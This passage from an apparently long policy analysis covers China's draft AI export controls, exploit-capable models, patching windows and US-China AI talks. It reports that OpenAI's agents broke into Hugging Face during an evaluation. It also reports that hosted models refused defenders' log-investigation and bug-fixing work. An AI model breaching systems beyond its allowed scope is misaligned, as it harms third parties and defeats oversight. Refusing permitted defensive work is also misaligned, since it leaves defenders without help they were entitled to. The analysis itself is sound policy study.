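Some early evidence suggests that open releases can go ahead. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The post came six days after the draft was published, so registration cannot have taken long. But registering is simpler than getting a licence, and a state outlet had reason to pick cases that would reassure the industry.

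DeepSeek's registration also suggests the draft covers more than the very largest models. Two days earlier, ChinaTalk had found no DeepSeek model above two trillion parameters. The company may have registered because of a ranking, another entry on the list, or caution.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and a flaw-finding tool

Kimi K3 is outside the controls because Moonshot has already published its weights. It would otherwise need a licence because its 2.8 trillion parameters meet the size test, regardless of its ranking and even though it is well below the compute limit. A successor of the same size would need an automatic licence before an open release, or an ordinary one if Moonshot gave the weights privately to a foreign customer. Removing hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, would not exempt a model of that size.

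GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model at writing exploits, yet it is below both the size and compute limits. Its 753 billion parameters are well under half the size limit. It could fall under the large-model entry only through a ranking. A top-ten place for a specialised ability is plausible, since Z.ai's own figures put it slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws. The vulnerability-discovery entry might also apply if officials use it for general-purpose models as well as dedicated tools.

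The draft controls do not affect GLM-5.3 in practice, because Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, 52 days before the draft. If the controls had been in force that summer, Z.ai could have applied for an automatic licence. The proposed process for open releases is meant to be quick, and the ministry has not mentioned a test of hacking ability as part of it. Z.ai's own safety delay could have lasted longer than the government's procedure.

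A company that sold a flaw-finding tool abroad would face tighter rules, because the easier treatment for open releases would not cover a private tool. If the tool met the performance benchmarks, installing it on a foreign bank's machines would count as transferring the technology and require a licence. If the tool could also generate malware that evades detection and attacks government systems, the company could not export it at all.

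The company could instead keep the tool in China and let the bank upload its code for inspection. The ministry exempts online access to restricted large models, but the exemption doesn't mention flaw-finding tools, so the company might still need to ask. The controls also don't cover products made with listed technology, and the company could argue that a report on the bank's code is such a product.

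China's 2021 vulnerability rules would limit this service in any case. The company could tell the bank about unpublished flaws in the bank's own software, but not in software the bank had bought from someone else. For a foreign customer that mostly uses other companies' software, this might be a bigger obstacle than the export licence.

### Misuse, intellectual property or leverage?

The Chinese government says it wants to prevent misuse. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson said technologies that generate malicious code could threaten China and others if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained them. This aim explains the two hacking entries well but the large-model tests less well, since neither size nor popularity shows how dangerous a model is. The government also proposes to approve open releases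 automatically, even though they give attackers the most freedom.

Protecting intellectual property fits the model tests better. ChinaTalk sorts the entries by purpose and puts frontier models, chips and clusters mainly under intellectual property, and hacking and training data mainly under state security. It adds that China's leader, Xi Jinping, does not separate the two, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property relates to national security.

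The state-run Global Times makes a similar argument in *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*. It says American investment restrictions have led some US funds to require Chinese start-ups to leave China entirely, and cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its staff and technology to the United States. The draft would give Beijing a way to stop such moves. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, a similar sale could require an export licence.

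Chinese companies already give away their models' weights, but they usually keep their training code and data private, so an open release reveals much less than the sale of a company does. Publishing models has also gained them users and trust abroad. A government that wanted both to protect its companies' methods and to spread their models might well write rules like these.

Some commentators see the controls as a bargaining tool. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a Hong Kong commentary, argues that China used to worry about foreign restrictions and now has leverage of its own. It says Washington controls chips and other hardware, while China can control applications and advanced manufacturing. The ministry says the measures do not target any country.

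Other Chinese measures support the idea that Beijing uses export controls as leverage. In 2020, it added algorithms to the same catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. In the same week as Announcement 48, China announced controls on items related to drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers. On 30 November it added some humanoid robots, months after Washington restricted foreign ones, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026).

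Even so, AI models are a weaker bargaining tool than solar equipment or robots. China cannot take back weights already downloaded, and American companies have stronger models of their own. Beijing could threaten to hold back future models, but Chinese developers would then lose the foreign users they have worked to win. Leverage therefore explains the list as a whole better than it explains the AI entries. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia gave another explanation in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, calling the move a response to Western rules on technological sovereignty.

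### Registration now, licences later

The registration requirement took effect on 16 October and lasts until the final catalogue replaces it. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user, or lets a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. Companies also have to register exports they had begun but not finished. They must report the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

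ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that introduced registration alongside the draft. It thinks Beijing is gathering data before deciding which technologies should need an export licence. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the announcement distinguishes licensing a technology from transferring ownership of it, but does not specify when a permanent, exclusive licence amounts to a sale.

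The public comment period closed on 15 November, and no final version appears to have come out in the following weeks. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a 1 December note from the South Korean law firm Yulchon, still describes the list as a draft whose final scope the government has not yet decided.

The previous revision took about six months. The ministries published that draft on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and adopted it on 15 July. At the same pace, they would adopt the AI controls in late April 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on one earlier case, and the AI list is longer and more contested.

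The ministries' announcement of 15 July 2025 took effect on the day it appeared. If new controls also take effect immediately, companies may have no time to adjust after seeing the final text. ChinaTalk points out that developers with very large models therefore have an incentive to release them early, because the controls would not cover weights that are already public.

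## How do these models change competition between states?

AI models that can find software flaws help states spy on and attack each other, and also repair their own systems. Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison, though some Chinese commentators make it. The United States and China each call the other's models a threat. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, but nothing they have announced limits what the models can do. Russia is not part of these arrangements.

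### Zhou Hongyi's nuclear comparison

The Decoder reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, has called Mythos's ability to find flaws and build attacks on its own the "cyber-nuclear weapons of the AI era". He argued that nuclear powers never fought a nuclear war because each could deter the other, and that China needs an equivalent deterrent in cybersecurity. Zhou was presenting his company's tools at the time, so he had a commercial reason to make the threat sound large.

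Unlike a nuclear missile, an exploit often stops working after the other side learns about it, because the software's maker can repair the flaw. A state that demonstrates an exploit to make its threat believable may therefore lose the use of it, but an exploit that is kept secret can't deter other states.

A capable model weakens this objection, since it can find new flaws to replace the repaired ones. A state could advertise the model and keep each exploit secret. But a rival can run its own model on the same software and repair flaws before anyone uses them. The number of flaws left unrepaired would depend on how often different models find the same ones. Lebovic found that two Chinese models achieved more together than either did alone, which suggests that each would miss some flaws the other finds.

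Threatening to retaliate also requires knowing who attacked. When the AI company Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried it out (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it during an evaluation. No government had ordered the attack, so a threat of retaliation would not have deterred anyone.

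Anyone can copy an open-weight model, whereas few states can build nuclear weapons. A threat of retaliation that would restrain a government may have little effect on a criminal whom nobody can identify. North Korean groups have used the attack framework ARTEX, and CrowdStrike thinks an individual probably used it against South Korean financial institutions.

Recent events don't support the comparison either. American companies had the strongest models throughout 2026, yet the Chinese group Vapor Panda attacked American defence companies in October. The American lead evidently did not deter espionage. It might still deter much worse attacks, such as one on a power grid, but this is hard to test because ordinary military force also deters them.

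Zhou is more persuasive about "one-sided transparency", his fear that the United States could search Chinese systems with Mythos while China has no model as good to search them itself. Anthropic does bar Chinese-controlled companies from its models. This imbalance is a good reason for China to want a strong model for defence, and it doesn't depend on deterrence.

Zhou also said that Washington wants an absolute monopoly on this ability, and cited the June export order against Anthropic's models. But the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access to Mythos 5 before the order, and the US government lifted the order within three weeks. American policy looks more like selective access for trusted organisations, which would still leave China out.

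### Why defensive tools look offensive

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six major AI risks in an article in September. The first was political, and he wrote that hostile forces were using AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. On cybersecurity, he wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. Martin notes that Chen did not discuss China's own use of AI in cyberattacks.

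American officials make similar accusations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Both governments have reason for concern because finding a flaw takes the same work whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. A state can see that a rival is finding thousands of flaws, but not who receives the list or what they do with it. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

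| Measure | Defensive purpose | What the other side may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Repairing important software before similar models spread | American agencies could learn of flaws in software that China uses |
| China's two-day reporting rule | Getting flaws repaired and warning users | The Ministry of State Security can see flaws before they are fixed |
| Qihoo 360's flaw-finding system | Protecting Chinese networks | The company reports flaws to the Chinese government |
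| American limits on access to Mythos | Keeping the model from attackers | China's defenders have to work with weaker tools |

The fear about China is better supported than the fear about the United States. Chinese documents show that the Ministry of State Security has access to a database of reported flaws. There is no public evidence that Glasswing's partners pass flaws to American intelligence, but Beijing has reason to be suspicious because American agencies do keep some flaws secret for their own operations.

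Repairing flaws quickly and publicly can reduce such suspicion, but neither side has done this well. Nearly all the flaws Mythos Preview found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model, and Z.ai has taken down its public ledger.

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced models could change cyber operations within months. By mid-September, reports of flaws had reached record levels, but Martin found no comparable rise in attacks. The large ARTEX campaigns by Chinese groups became known later, so there is now more evidence for the American fear.

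Washington also worries about Chinese use of American models. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Leaked documents appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure, which is hard to explain as defence.

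American analysts disagree about how much the US lead over China matters. Remler argues that a Chinese model able to run a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States whether or not an American model is better, so governments should measure what Chinese models can do and worry less about rankings. Bessent gives the lead itself more weight. The two views are compatible only if someone uses the stronger American models to fix systems before Chinese models catch up.

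### Who can use the time to patch?

In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag behind closed models by four to seven months. It treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Those defenders had 140 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of the weights of GLM-5.3, which writes browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview does.

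Only Project Glasswing's partners and the other organisations with access could use the time directly. A hospital without access could still benefit, because partners such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation could repair software it used. But software that a hospital or factory had written for itself would have stayed unexamined unless its owner had another good model.

Chinese organisations had no access, although they also benefit from fixes to Linux and other shared software. Software used only in China is exposed while the American lead lasts, because a rival has a better tool for finding flaws than the defenders do. The same is true of Russia.

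The patch must also reach the machines. Suppose a maker learns of a flaw on the first day and releases a fix after 50 days, leaving 90 days before a similar open-weight model appears. If a constant share of the remaining machines installs the fix each day, then:

share still unpatched = 0.5^(days since the fix / days for half the machines to update)

If half of the remaining vulnerable machines update every 30 days, 12.5% are still vulnerable when the model appears after 90 days, compared with 84% if half update every year. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the same window can be long enough to patch browsers and far too short to patch factory equipment.

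A fix can increase the risk to owners who don't install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. GLM-5.3-Flash's cheap browser exploit, for example, used two publicly known flaws. As more flaws become public, cheap models have more ways to attack old machines.

Some systems can't be updated quickly, or at all. A factory may be able to stop a production line only once a year, and manufacturers often stop supporting old routers and medical devices. A better flaw-finding model does little to help the owners of such equipment, who have to isolate it from the internet or replace it. Either option takes money and planning, and several months is a short time to do it.

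Defenders would also benefit from quicker warnings. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 23 days after the weights were released. Remler recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Properly testing a model's skill at long attacks may take longer, but defenders would learn from even a preliminary result which repairs had become urgent.

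### What open weights did for Hugging Face

Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the July break-in. OpenAI's agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face had AI agents go through the log to reconstruct the attack, list the stolen passwords and keys, and separate real damage from decoys. It said this took hours instead of the usual days.

Fortune (2026) reported that two American models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of this work, so the investigators turned to GLM-5.2. Because GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own machines, using it did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

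The programmer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Hugging Face advised organisations to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but said the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The Hugging Face case shows that defenders can need an open-weight model, but it does not show that they need one that can write exploits. The company needed a model that could read logs and recognise hostile code. A version with less hacking ability, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, might have done this just as well, though nobody has published a comparison. Closed models could also become more useful if their developers loosened their filters for verified investigators, but the investigators would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

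David Sacks, a White House adviser, used the incident to argue against restricting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also cited one developer's anecdotal report that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. His argument is reasonable for repairing bugs and studying attacks, where a refusal hurts the defender and an attacker can use a Chinese model instead. It is weaker for long attacks, because American models are still much better at them and looser limits would give attackers more capability than Chinese models offer.

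The main argument for limiting open releases is that nobody can undo them, which UK AISI says creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right points. A limit on release has to come before publication, and Beijing would have to impose it on Z.ai or DeepSeek. China's draft export rules would instead approve new open-weight releases almost automatically.

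*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China. Such models would give defenders an alternative to GLM, but attackers could keep using GLM-5.3 and could probably remove the refusals from an American open-weight model as well.

### The House report on Chinese models

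Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models on 20 November. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove because companies can modify them, rename them and build them into other products.

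American companies already use Chinese models widely. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to different models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens in American usage of the service. The figure excludes companies that run models on their own machines. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the coding company Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models.

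The chairmen argue that American companies take a security risk when they use Chinese models, because the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. They also argue that attackers use these models, citing Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 writes exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, and the autumn attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which the attacker used a DeepSeek model.

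The lawmakers' proposed restrictions mostly address the first risk. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the restrictions would ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop agencies and companies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. Banning DeepSeek from its offices would not have protected a South Korean bank from an attacker using the model.

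Uren thinks the chairmen are vague about what could go wrong when a company uses a Chinese model, and points out that any AI system could have hidden problems. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted. This is a sensible precaution against accidents and sabotage. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have stronger evidence that outsiders can't assess.

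The chairmen also write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. The test results support this for writing exploits but not for complete attacks on a network, so the statement is too broad.

A ban could also leave some defenders worse off. A power company that faced a break-in like Hugging Face's might not be allowed to use GLM-5.2 to investigate it. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee said it was examining whether American cyber defenders were being forced to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. To address this, the November report proposes a national open-weight programme that would give American developers public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren considers this the best of the 12 recommendations because American open-weight models are not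 as good as Chinese ones. Until the programme produces a comparable model, the proposed bans would leave defenders without an equivalent replacement.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump ruled out negotiating limits on AI development. During the visit, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

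The September summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American and Chinese announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

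In November, the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

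| Subject | Whose account is it? | Does it cover cyber-capable models? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments' | It could, but neither announcement mentions them |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' | Probably, if "incident" includes a cyberattack |
| Human control of AI in general | China's, in Xi's words | Only as a broad principle |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's | Only if a cyberattack counts as a major military operation |

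The incident channel is the most relevant to cyber-capable models. A commentary from Tsinghua University's security institute (CISS) warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese state company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. The US government could have used such a channel to explain that the break-in was a failed test, but only after OpenAI had informed the government.

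Beijing would also have to believe the explanation. A government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident, and China routinely denies conducting cyberattacks. If a closed model was involved, the developer's records could support an honest explanation, but an open-weight model on a private server might leave no evidence.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents the channel covers or what each side has to report. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest learning from the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. They argue that such talks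 last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. By that standard, a procedure for reporting AI break-ins would be a better start than "risks and benefits", which is a very broad subject.

The Shenzhen understanding would have changed little about the attacks seen so far. In both the 2025 Claude campaign and Vapor Panda's campaign, people set the goals and stepped in at important points, so a rule requiring human involvement would have allowed both campaigns. Much of this activity is also espionage, which governments may not regard as a military operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

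### Where Russia stands

Russia was discussed at the September summit but did not take part, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Russia appears to have taken no public position on the incident channel and to have no similar channel with the United States.

Russia's absence from the new channel between the United States and China matters because Russian hackers can use Chinese models. The Russian military group APT28 used Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. If investigators identified only the model, or a Chinese tool such as ARTEX, Washington could blame Beijing for a Russian attack. China could use the channel to deny involvement, but it might not know who was responsible, and neither country has an equivalent way to ask Moscow.
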